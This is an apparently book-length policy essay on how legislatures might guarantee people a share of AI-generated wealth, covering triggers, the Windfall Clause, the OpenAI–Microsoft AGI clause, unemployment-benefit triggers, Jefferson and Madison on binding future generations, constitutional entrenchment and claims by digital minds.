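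Renewal dates can be staggered so that only part of the payment comes up for renewal at a time. For example, the 40 a year could be split into five equal parts, each renewed for five years at a time, with one part coming up every year. If leverage collapsed after year five, the parts renewed earlier would still have time to run, so payments would fall gradually, to 33, 26, 19, 12 and finally 5. The ten-year total would be 295, compared with 225 if everything expired together. This assumes that owners would keep renewing at the going rate even if they saw the collapse coming, which they might not do. Staggering would also give owners less to gain from racing to strengthen their position before any one date, since only a fifth of the payment would be at stake. But the legislature could no longer change everything quickly. If it discovered that its tax fell on software while hardware earned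 the money, the last part of the old rule would survive for up to five years.

The legislature could also set a permanent floor beneath terms that it revises regularly. Suppose the owners agree to pay 35 a year for five years, and never less than 15 a year after that. People are then sure of 250 over ten years, the same as in the fixed deal. If they keep their leverage, they might negotiate a total as high as 375. Owners would probably ask for something in return, such as lower payments at the start.

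The floor would be the hardest part to revise, so lawmakers would need to be more confident about its unit and amount than about anything above it. A low floor is safer in a slump, but later governments might treat it as all they owe, as Canada did with its $4 annuity.

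## Commitments that take effect when automation reaches a set level

Nobody knows when households will need the money, so a legislature might prefer a trigger, a measured event set in advance that brings a commitment into force. For example, the government could be required to pay every adult $1,000 a month once unemployment had averaged more than 10% for three months. The labour department would certify the figure, and the payments would stop after unemployment had stayed below 7% for a year.

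Lawmakers have to choose what to measure, where to set the threshold, who certifies that the country has crossed it, what happens then, and whether anything can stop the payments later. A mistake in any of these choices can make the promise nearly worthless. For example, if the official unemployment count leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, the couple in the rented flat could both lose their jobs for good, give up looking, and soon drop out of the count meant to trigger their payments.

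### Why an early promise costs little

If a company thinks a milestone has a 10% chance of being reached, promising to pay $100 billion when it is reached has an expected cost of $10 billion. If payment is ten years away and the company discounts future money at 8% a year, the expected cost today is less than $5 billion. Once the milestone looks 90% likely, the expected cost is $90 billion before discounting, and the company will be much more resistant to making the promise.

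This kind of deal is easier to make when households think automation is more likely to reach the set level than the company does. Households that put the chance at 50% value each promised dollar at 50 cents, while the company expects it to cost less, so both sides can think they have a bargain. The company would also pay only in a future where it was very rich.

But a promise can also be cheap because the company expects to escape it. If the company thinks it has an even chance of escaping when the milestone arrives, its expected cost falls from ten cents to five, and the promise is worth less to households too.

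### Profits as a share of world output

The best-developed proposal of this kind is the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company agrees to donate part of its profits if they become enormous. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, argue that American company law would let directors sign it, largely because the expected cost is low and the company would gain goodwill. They measure profits before tax against the output of the whole world, and offer these rates as an illustration:

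| Profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would donate about a tenth of them. In another example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion.

The total owed rises smoothly with profits, so a company always keeps more by earning more, and there is no single threshold at which it would start hiding profits. The 1% band lets everyone practice while little money is at stake. Early payments would make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. World output is now around $120 trillion, so payments would start at annual profits of about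 $120 billion, which a few technology companies have reached. The 20% rate would start at $1.2 trillion, a level no company has come near.

The clause depends heavily on one company earning most of the profits. A single company with profits of 9% of world output would donate 1.6% of world output. If ten companies earned 0.9% each, they would together donate 0.08%, a twentieth as much from the same total profits. Leicht and Ball warn that the profits might go to ordinary firms with fewer staff. That would be a serious problem for this trigger, because the couple could lose their jobs without any company approaching the threshold.

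Companies can also hold down their reported profits, for example by buying equipment they don't need. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using a company's market value instead, since managers who lowered it would upset their shareholders. The company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. Under either measure, the money would go to a charitable distributor, so the couple would have no claim to it unless the distributor's rules gave them one.

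### Safety nets and tiers of unemployment

In April OpenAI proposed safety nets that would expand automatically when AI disruption crossed preset thresholds, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*. The extra help would be temporary. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects that OpenAI would aim this help at "industry-specific displacement". An earlier federal scheme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, had similarly narrow eligibility rules. An online critique, *Policy Analysis*, adds that OpenAI does not say who would define the measures of displacement.

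Anthropic (2026) offers a more specific framework, which sorts its recommendations into three tiers. Its main trigger is the unemployment rate, because people understand it and the government publishes it regularly.

| Unemployment | What Anthropic recommends or suggests exploring | What would happen automatically |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts for more people, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that keep staff | Nothing |
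| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments for basic needs, rules on how fast firms displace workers | Unemployment benefits would last longer |
| Above historical peaks | Sustained income support, new taxes, perhaps a basic income or a wealth fund | Unemployment benefits would last longer still |

All of this is advice to the government. Even the automatic parts would need a new law, and Anthropic says only that the country should consider them. Everything else would require Congress to act when the time came. The proposals are vaguest for the highest tier, which most resembles an entitlement to AI wealth. Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for that tier, although it is willing to pay its "fair share".

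Anthropic does not want to delay the capital accounts until a trigger is met, because savings need time to grow. At 5% a year after inflation, $5,000 deposited 20 years before a worker needs it grows to about $13,300, compared with about $5,500 if it is deposited two years before.

The thresholds would cause trouble if Congress copied them into law. Gizmodo presumes that "unprecedented" means above 25%, roughly the level of the Great Depression, but the official monthly series, which starts in 1948, peaked at 14.8% in April 2020. The gap between those two readings is about 17 million people out of work. The middle tier could also take effect late. Unemployment has reached 10% in only three downturns since 1948, and in one of them it reached that level in October 2009, four months after the recession officially ended.

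The unemployment rate also does not show whether lost jobs will come back, so somebody would still have to decide whether a shock was temporary or lasting. Anthropic would respond to a temporary shock with temporary help and to a lasting one with permanent changes. It warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse by tying income more closely to employment.

### A basic income that grows as the labour share falls

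Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs, two economists, have proposed starting with a small basic income that grows as the labour share falls. Like a promised share of capital income, the payment would adjust by itself. One possible formula is

payment = $500 + ½ × (60% − labour share) × output per person

If output were $100,000 per person, everyone would receive $500 a year at a labour share of 60%, $5,500 at 50% and $25,500 at 10%. If output per person also doubled, the payment at a 10% labour share would be $50,500.

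A gradual rule gives owners no single date on which to resist, and the office that pays people would exist before they depended on it. But the payment still depends on which measure is chosen. The two American figures for workers' share in 2026 were 52.8% and 49.6%, a gap worth $1,600 a year to each person under this formula. The labour share also counts the pay of executives and AI engineers, including many of their stock awards, so it might hardly move if their pay soared while the bookkeeper's disappeared.

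### A pause at a capability threshold

In a work-in-progress note from Forethought, William MacAskill has sketched a commitment that would trigger negotiations instead of payments. The United States would commit in advance to pause the most advanced AI development for one month when an intelligence explosion was about to begin. During that month, it would hold an international convention to draft treaties, including measures to protect democracy and give people economic power once their labour was obsolete. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

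A panel of experts would decide whether AI had crossed the threshold, using technical tests, investment figures and economic statistics as a guide. MacAskill wants the date to be late enough for politicians to see what is coming and for AI to help them think it through, but early enough that no country is yet far more powerful than the rest, so that a threat to withhold essential equipment, for example, is still credible.

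A leading country might see no reason to pause. MacAskill replies that pausing would reduce the risk of theft, interrupted supplies or even attack by frightened rivals, and that a month is short enough for the country to keep its lead. He admits that the plan works best if the explosion takes months or a few years. A reader commenting on the note worries that the benchmark could be met when no explosion is happening, but acknowledges that some countries might concede more because they expect never to have to honour their commitments.

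### Fifty years of extended unemployment benefits

The United States has had a triggered benefit since 1970. When a state's unemployment is high enough, the Extended Benefits programme adds 13 or 20 weeks to regular unemployment insurance, which lasts 26 weeks in most states. Wenger and Walters (2006), in *Why triggers fail (and what to do about it)*, ran simulations on data from 1970 to 2005 and concluded that the triggers fail as a policy tool and that minor adjustments were unlikely to help.

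One fault is that the rule in force in every state relies on the insured unemployment rate, the share of covered workers who are claiming regular benefits. Only 26% of unemployed Americans received regular benefits in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* (2014), so this rate can stay low while many people are out of work.

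The same rule requires the rate to be at least 5% and at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the two previous years. Suppose a state's rate jumps from 3% to 5.5% and stays there. In the second year it is 129% of the two-year average, but in the third it is 100%, so the extra benefits stop even though the rate has not fallen.

Congress also made the trigger harder to reach just as people needed it. *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* (Acosta, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) lists every rule since 1970. In 1981 Congress ended a national trigger that could switch on the benefits everywhere, and in 1982, during a severe recession, it raised the threshold for states from 4% to 5%. Congress has mostly relied on emergency laws instead. It passed eight between 1958 and 2008, and the programmes they created typically began after the recession was over.

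In 2020 the trigger at first worked well, and the extended benefits switched on in every state except South Dakota. A few months later, they began switching off too early. *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) explains that the insured rate has not counted people on extended benefits since a change in the law in 1980. The rate therefore fell as unemployed people used up their regular benefits and moved to the extended ones. In Minnesota it fell to 4.80%, just under the threshold, when 7.41% of the labour force was still claiming some kind of benefit. More than 25,000 people there were receiving extended benefits when they stopped, though a new law soon made them eligible for another programme. The benefits stopped in the same way in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people had been relying on them.

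The Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers* (1994) found that triggers based on total unemployment would cover substantially more people who had exhausted their benefits. States could choose to add such a trigger, but only ten had done so before the pandemic. States normally pay half the cost of the extra weeks, and Acosta and colleagues note that many adopted optional triggers only when the federal government was paying the full cost. Budget rules also discourage Congress from making benefits automatic, because its scorekeepers count an automatic benefit as new spending even though Congress usually passes something similar in an emergency.

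A benefit can also change the statistic that determines whether it is paid. Acosta and colleagues estimate that adding 13 weeks of unemployment benefits raises unemployment by 0.28 percentage points when people could otherwise claim for less than 60 weeks, and has almost no effect when they could already claim for longer. An unconditional income might instead lower measured unemployment, because recipients who stopped looking for work would no longer count as unemployed. That fall could then end the payments that had let them stop looking.

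### The AGI clause

In 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI" technology. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is hard to use in a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a reported 2023 agreement that replaced this test of capability with a financial one. AGI would exist only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

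TechRadar describes the original clause as one that OpenAI alone could trigger. Since AGI would end Microsoft's rights, OpenAI had a reason to declare it early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. That October, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The companies also limited the effect of a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived, but the panel's confirmation would still end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue.

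The new arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the definition and the process were unchanged. The trigger was removed in April, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed it had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*,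 2026), which is looser than the definition in its charter.

An expert panel might have settled such an argument, but OpenAI and Microsoft preferred certainty. They were free to delete the clause because nobody else had a right to enforce it. If a government and an AI company agreed on a trigger for household payments, they could also delete it later unless households, or a trustee acting for them, had to consent.

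### Early and late indicators

The AGI clause relied on an early indicator, and extended benefits rely on a late one. Early indicators leave more time to act but give more false alarms.

| Indicator | When it would probably react | Common cause of a false alarm | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Before most job losses | Firms are slow to use what AI can do | Companies can train a model for the test or hold it back |
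| AI company revenue | As firms adopt AI | AI helps workers instead of replacing them | Companies can move sales to an affiliate |
| Labour share | Perhaps only when automation is far advanced | Older technology or a change in profit margins | High pay at the top can hide losses below |
| Unemployment | After people lose their jobs | An ordinary recession | People who stop looking disappear from the count |

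The fault listed in the last row can greatly distort the unemployment rate. Suppose 95 of 100 people in the labour force have jobs and automation eliminates 20 of those jobs. If everyone who loses a job keeps looking for another, unemployment rises to 25%. If they all stop looking, it is 5 out of 80, or about 6%. The same job losses would then fall in Anthropic's highest tier or near its lowest, depending on how many people kept looking for work. This happened on a smaller scale in November, when American unemployment fell while employers were cutting jobs.

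Workers can also lose much of their pay without losing their jobs. The bookkeeper's employer might keep her on at half her salary to check the software's work, and the van driver might get 15 hours a week instead of 40. Neither would count as unemployed. Anthropic therefore wants governments to track wages, underemployment, labour force participation and the share of national income that goes to workers as well, but it does not say what level of any of these should trigger a payment.

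Whether an early indicator is worth its false alarms depends on what it sets off. Suppose there is a 30% chance of mass job losses. An early indicator would always catch them in time, but would also go off in three out of ten cases where no such losses followed, which makes the chance of a false alarm 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. A late indicator never gives a false alarm but reacts two years after the losses begin. If F is the harm from a false alarm and D is the harm from the delay, the early indicator is better when

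0.21F < 0.30D

that is, when a false alarm does less than about 1.4 times as much harm as the delay. That is probably true of a small payment that can stop again, or of registering every resident for one. It may well be false of a permanent transfer of half of every AI company. A legislature could reasonably use capability tests to start the small steps and require evidence from wages or employment before the large ones.

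### When the payer no longer needs the recipients

A late trigger has another disadvantage if leverage is falling, because payments start when the couple have little left to withhold. In the earlier bargaining example, owners gained 30 by breaking a promise of 40 once they could produce 90 alone. An agreement to pay 40 only once machines can produce 90 alone would take effect just when owners could gain by breaking it, and there would be no earlier payments to make a breach look unusual.

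The repeated small payments in the Windfall Clause would help a little. O'Keefe and colleagues also mention a stronger arrangement, in which the company gives a nonprofit special bonds upfront that convert into shares if profits reach the windfall level. Because the nonprofit would already hold the bonds, the company could avoid paying only by refusing to honour a security it had issued, which would worry its other investors. A trustee could hold similar bonds for households. The company could still dispute whether it had reached the threshold, so the contract should let the trustee inspect its accounts and convert the bonds automatically if the company refused access.

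## Whether present people may bind future ones

An entitlement that outlasts people's leverage will probably outlast the people who negotiated it. The couple's children, and everyone born later, would live under terms they never accepted. Lawyers call this the problem of the dead hand. Thomas Jefferson raised this objection with James Madison in September 1789, while he was the American minister in Paris and the French were drafting a constitution.

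### Jefferson's nineteen years

Jefferson, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, starts from a principle he considers self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and keep what it yields without using it up. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's natural right to land ends at death. Heirs and creditors receive the land only because the laws of their society give it to them.
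2. So nobody has a natural right to load land with debts that later holders must pay. Otherwise people could spend the income of several generations in advance, and the land would belong to the dead.
3. A whole society has no more rights than its members have between them.
4. The law of a country can make an heir pay a creditor, but no such law stands above two generations, which are like two independent nations.
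5. A generation can therefore bind only itself, and its debts, laws and constitution lapse when it has gone.

Since people die at different times, Jefferson counted a generation as gone once most of those who were adults when the law passed had died. Using the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths, he imagined a society with that many births a year. It would always contain 348,417 people aged 21 or over, half of whom would die within 18 years and eight months, which he rounded up to 19 years.

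At today's lifespans, the same calculation would probably give more than thirty years. If medicine greatly slowed ageing, the original majority might never die, and the law would then never lapse. The rule is also hard on the young, since the couple's seven-year-old daughter would be 26 when a law passed today expired under Jefferson's figure, and about 40 under a modern one.

Jefferson argues that letting each generation repeal the laws it dislikes is not enough, because representation is unequal, factions capture assemblies and bribery corrupts them, so a bad law can survive even when most people oppose it. He would also give little protection to people who had paid for an old privilege, because the seller "had no right to convey" it. On that view, a pension fund that bought AI shares at full price could ask a later legislature for generosity but could not demand compensation.

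### Madison's reply

Madison answered Jefferson in February 1790, while Congress was arguing over the debts of the Revolutionary War. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, he accepted that the living may own the earth in its natural state, but argued that the dead also left improvements, and that people who enjoy these owe something for them. If a country borrows to repel an invader, grandchildren who grow up free benefit too. Madison's test was that the burdens one generation passes on should not exceed the benefits. He admitted that few of the burdens nations had inherited would meet it.

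If the present generation leaves machines that raise output per person from $100,000 to $1 million, together with a duty to pay everyone $15,000 a year, the next generation is far better off than if it had inherited neither. An income floor that the state paid for by borrowing, without building anything, would leave the next generation worse off, as in Jefferson's example of a French king who borrows from Genoa so that his contemporaries can "eat, drink, and be merry" and leaves the interest to their successors. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* calls such debts taxation without representation.

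However, Madison's test treats a generation as one person. If a few heirs received the machines while everybody paid for the floor through a sales tax, the generation as a whole would gain, but many of its members might not.

Madison also had practical objections. If all laws expired, most property rights would expire with them, and people would fight over whether to restore the old distribution. Property would lose value as the expiration date approached. Jefferson had argued that obstacles can keep a legislature from repealing a bad law, and Madison replied that they can also keep it from renewing a good one. Americans lost their enhanced health subsidies in 2025 when Congress did not renew them.

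His alternative was tacit consent, under which people who do not object to a law count as accepting it. He doubted that any society could do without it, because otherwise everyone who came of age would have to agree expressly to majority rule. But silence is good evidence of consent only when objecting might achieve something. An adult in 2060 who has no paid work to withhold, and whose vote no longer matters much, may keep quiet because protest is useless. Tacit consent best justifies an inherited rule while later people still have the power to change it.

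### Ulysses and his crew

Later writers have often compared a constitution to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without swimming to his death. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how government by consent can fit with rules that people ratified two centuries ago. According to Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes answers that a group must settle how to decide before it can decide anything together. If the losers of every vote could reopen the voting rules, nobody could govern, so a fixed procedure gives later people a power they would otherwise lack.

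Holmes's *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* (2012) points out that binding rules can also help a government borrow more cheaply, by making its commitment to repay loans reliable. His *Can Constitutions Think?* adds that a good constitution gives the power to correct mistakes to people other than those who made them, because politicians hate admitting error.

Jon Elster developed the comparison with Ulysses in 1979 but later came to doubt it. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He notes that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

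The philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that Ulysses knows he will be out of his mind when he asks to be untied, whereas a later majority that wants to change a law usually just disagrees. He adds that the crew carry out an exact order, while judges have to interpret vague principles. Kis replies that these objections would also count against elected parliaments, whose few hundred members use their own judgement and may disagree with most citizens. He thinks people can reasonably bind themselves to a procedure because it tends to produce better decisions, even if they don't expect to become irrational.

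In the lecture *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. For AI wealth, it isn't obvious whether to trust present or future people. Voters in 2046 will know more about which taxes raise money, but they may be less able to insist on receiving any of it. Present people therefore have a better case for guaranteeing everyone a claim than for deciding how the state should fund it.

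In *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments*, Hohnerlein similarly finds it harder to justify preventing ordinary majorities from changing economic policy than preventing them from changing democratic procedures and rights that ensure respect for individuals. A guaranteed minimum could count as such a right, because people who fear hunger can hardly take part in politics freely. A particular tax or percentage looks much more like economic policy.

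### How long constitutions last

A constitution binds people less firmly than ropes bound Ulysses to the mast. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks what takes the place of the ropes when a popular president wants to ignore the constitution, and often nothing does. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced 792 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006 and found that they lasted 17 years on average. They estimate that half are gone by age 18 and that only 19% reach 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the halfway point at 19 years, the same as Jefferson's figure. The match is a coincidence, since constitutions end more often because of wars, coups and ambitious presidents than because a set term has run out.

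Rigid constitutions tend not to last as long as flexible ones. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years if it is one standard deviation easier to amend than average, and a 13% chance if it is one standard deviation harder. A legislature that makes an entitlement very hard to amend may therefore only increase the chance that a later government discards it along with the rest of the constitution. But a constitution can also survive because politicians amend away the parts they dislike. The 70% is the chance that the document lasts, and an entitlement inside it could disappear much sooner.

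### Germany's unamendable clauses

Germany has gone further than most countries in binding later voters. Two-thirds of each chamber can amend its Basic Law of 1949, but no majority can remove certain principles. These include human dignity, democracy, the rule of law, the federal system and the basic elements of the welfare state, according to the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Our Constitution*.

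One entitlement already rests on these principles. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court held that human dignity and the welfare-state principle together give everyone in need a right to a minimum income. The judges found that the legislature had calculated the existing benefit badly and ordered it to recalculate, but they did not set an amount themselves. The new calculation raised the payment for a single adult from €359 to €364 a month. The right to a minimum income was thus very secure, but the increase was small because the legislature still chose the amount.

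A two-thirds majority could change Germany's constitutional articles on property, because the unamendable clauses don't include them. Article 14 protects property and inheritance, and Article 15 allows the state to nationalise land, natural resources and means of production if it pays compensation. Later voters can therefore change the rules on ownership, though the principle of a floor is permanent.

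Even the permanent clauses of Germany's Basic Law can lapse. The 1949 text, reproduced by the Quill Project, describes the Basic Law as an order for "a transitional period" that will end when the German people freely adopt a new constitution, and a version of that provision remains today. This fits the view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* that a constitution can bind a government but arguably not a sovereign people. The permanent clauses have lasted 77 years, though in that time no government has had both the votes and the wish to abolish what they protect.

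### How property law limits the dead

Courts faced the same problem when landowners tried to control their estates after their deaths. The rule against perpetuities, which English judges developed from the 1680s, voids a gift unless its owner is certain to be determined within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when it was made. Suppose the founder of an AI company leaves shares to "whichever of my descendants are living in 2150". Everyone now alive might die within a few decades, and the 21 years could then run out long before 2150, so the traditional rule would void the gift. Like Jefferson's proposal, the rule lets living people plan for their own lifetimes and a little beyond.

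Lawmakers have since relaxed the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a trust can tie up property. England now allows 125 years for most new trusts. South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983, and many other American states weakened or abolished theirs, partly to attract business. The law professors Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated that by 2003 about $100 billion had moved to states that had done so. A founder could now put AI shares into a private trust that supports descendants indefinitely, even though people worry about creating a public entitlement that lasts too long.

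Charitable trusts have always been able to last for ever, so courts needed another way to deal with outdated ones. The doctrine of cy-près (from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible") lets a judge redirect a gift whose purpose has become impossible or impracticable. Francis Jackson of Boston left money to campaign against slavery. By the time a court ruled on the gift in 1867, the United States had abolished slavery, so the court redirected the money to help people who had been enslaved.

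Judges use this power cautiously. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth roughly $10 million to help the needy and support other good causes in Marin County, California. Within a few years the shares were worth more than $250 million, and Marin was one of the richest counties in America. The foundation managing the money asked a court to let it spend some in poorer places nearby. The court refused in 1986 because the money could still be spent in Marin, even if it would do more good elsewhere. A promise of AI wealth could go wrong in the same way if the wealth turned out far larger than anyone had planned for.

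An entitlement law could borrow from both doctrines. As with perpetuities, it could forbid any permanent assignment of shares to named people and their descendants. It could also let every detailed formula lapse after, say, thirty years, with the old payments continuing until the legislature agreed on new terms. As with cy-près, a court could declare a tax obsolete if it no longer served the law's stated purpose. The law should list serious waste as a ground for doing so, or the court might be unable to act, as in the Buck case. Judges should probably not design the new tax, since voters cannot remove them. They could instead give the legislature two years to replace the old one, and name a default, such as a general tax on profits, that would apply if the legislature failed to do so.

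### Does a floor bind people less than a division of ownership?

A guaranteed minimum seems better for future people than a fixed division of ownership. It gives a child born in 2050 a claim but lets her generation decide who should own the data centres. A rule that permanently gave half of every AI company to the public and half to present shareholders and their heirs would settle that question before she was born.

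But the people who pay for the floor in 2050 will be future people too, so it gives some of them a claim on others. How much a permanent commitment restricts them depends on how much of their output it takes, and a small public stake in companies can restrict them less than a generous floor. The $15,000 floor used earlier would take 1.5% of output after tenfold growth, but 30% if output halved. A permanent public stake of 5% in companies whose profits made up a fifth of output would commit only 1%, and later voters could still tax or redistribute the rest.

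Mistakes in allocating ownership can grow more than mistakes in setting a basic income. People spend most of a basic income, so if a legislature sets it too high for ten years, the cost largely ends when it corrects the amount. An owner who receives 100 too much can reinvest it. At 7% a year, it becomes about 200 after ten years and 760 after thirty, and the owner can use some of that to resist a correction. This is a good reason to be more cautious about fixing ownership than about fixing a basic income, though fixing a basic income can also do harm.

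Another defence of the floor is that those who pay for it lose nothing they had a right to. In a passage from *Agrarian Justice* (1797) quoted in *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*, Thomas Paine argues that landowners made the improvements to their land but not the land itself, so they owe the community a "ground-rent". He wanted to use it to pay everyone £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from 50. The same reasoning could cover the land and radio frequencies that AI companies use, and perhaps the centuries of writing they train models on. It works less well for chips, which somebody had to design and build, so it supports a modest floor better than a very large one.

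A legislature that adopts neither a floor nor a new division of ownership also binds the child born in 2050. Suppose one person owns everything productive, nine own nothing, and each has one child. Under ordinary inheritance law, the next generation will have the same distribution, although none of its members voted for it. Jefferson thought that heirs inherit by society's permission. On that view, lawmakers who leave inheritance law unchanged are choosing to continue it.

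Hohnerlein distinguishes rules that people deliberately make hard to change from laws that become hard to change because they strengthen their beneficiaries. The difference matters when judging the lawmakers' intentions, but the child may be equally stuck with either. The dead-hand objection is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer inaction. A legislature has to compare how hard each arrangement would be to undo in 2050, including the one it would leave in place by doing nothing.

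### When the number of claimants changes

Anyone designing an entitlement also has to decide who can claim it. Each additional claimant reduces everybody else's payment if the total is fixed, or adds to the cost if the amount per person is fixed. The table applies this to the $350 billion a year that Sanders's fund might pay out and to a floor of $15,000, assuming that American output stays at $30 trillion.

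| Claimants | Each person's share of $350 billion | Cost of paying each person $15,000 | Cost as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | $1,030 | $5.1 trillion | 17% |
| 500 million | $700 | $7.5 trillion | 25% |
| 680 million | $515 | $10.2 trillion | 34% |

Today, output normally grows with the population because most newcomers eventually work. After full automation, another person would add a claim on AI wealth but hardly any output. Existing claimants would then have a financial reason to oppose immigration, and even to oppose other people having children.

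Alaska faced a small version of this conflict in 1980, when its first dividend plan would have paid each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959. The longest-standing residents would have received $1,050, and someone with one year of residence $50. The US Supreme Court struck the plan down in 1982, and Alaska paid everyone the same amount instead. Newcomers could challenge the plan in court because they already lived in Alaska, a remedy unavailable to people not yet born.

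Digital minds, meaning computer systems with experiences or interests, would make the problem much worse. Nobody knows whether such minds will exist or how to recognise them. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that such minds could copy themselves far faster than people can reproduce. If one mind and its copies doubled in number every month, there would be 4,096 of them after a year, and together they could claim $61 million a year under the $15,000 floor. In about two and a half years they would outnumber Americans. A fixed payment to each mind would become unaffordable, and an equal share of a fixed total would become almost worthless. If every copy could vote, the copies could also outvote everyone else on who should pay.

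Shulman and Bostrom also consider "super-beneficiaries", minds that get much more well-being than a person from the same resources. Anyone who wanted to maximise total well-being might give such minds nearly everything. As a compromise, Shulman and Bostrom discuss giving them 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. If the human population stayed the same, the economy would have to be 10,000 times its present size for people to have as much as they do now. If it grew further, both groups could be much better off than people are today, so a small share might satisfy humans who would never agree to equal division with billions of copies.

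A legislature could avoid the issue by limiting the entitlement to humans, but if digital minds turn out to matter morally, an unamendable rule would permanently exclude them. MacAskill raises the possibility of giving AI systems ownership of themselves, so that people would have to pay them for their work. The AI systems could then earn an income without drawing on the human entitlement, though they would compete with people to buy capital.

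The law could guarantee human residents an income floor now and let a later legislature admit other claimants, but only if it found new money for them. It could also require anyone who creates a digital mind, including a digital mind that copies itself, to set aside enough to support the new one. At a 5% return, an income of $15,000 a year requires $300,000, so few would make copies casually. But a digital mind might need only a few dollars' worth of electricity a year, so lawmakers would have to decide whether equal treatment meant giving it the same income as a person or an income that met its needs equally well.
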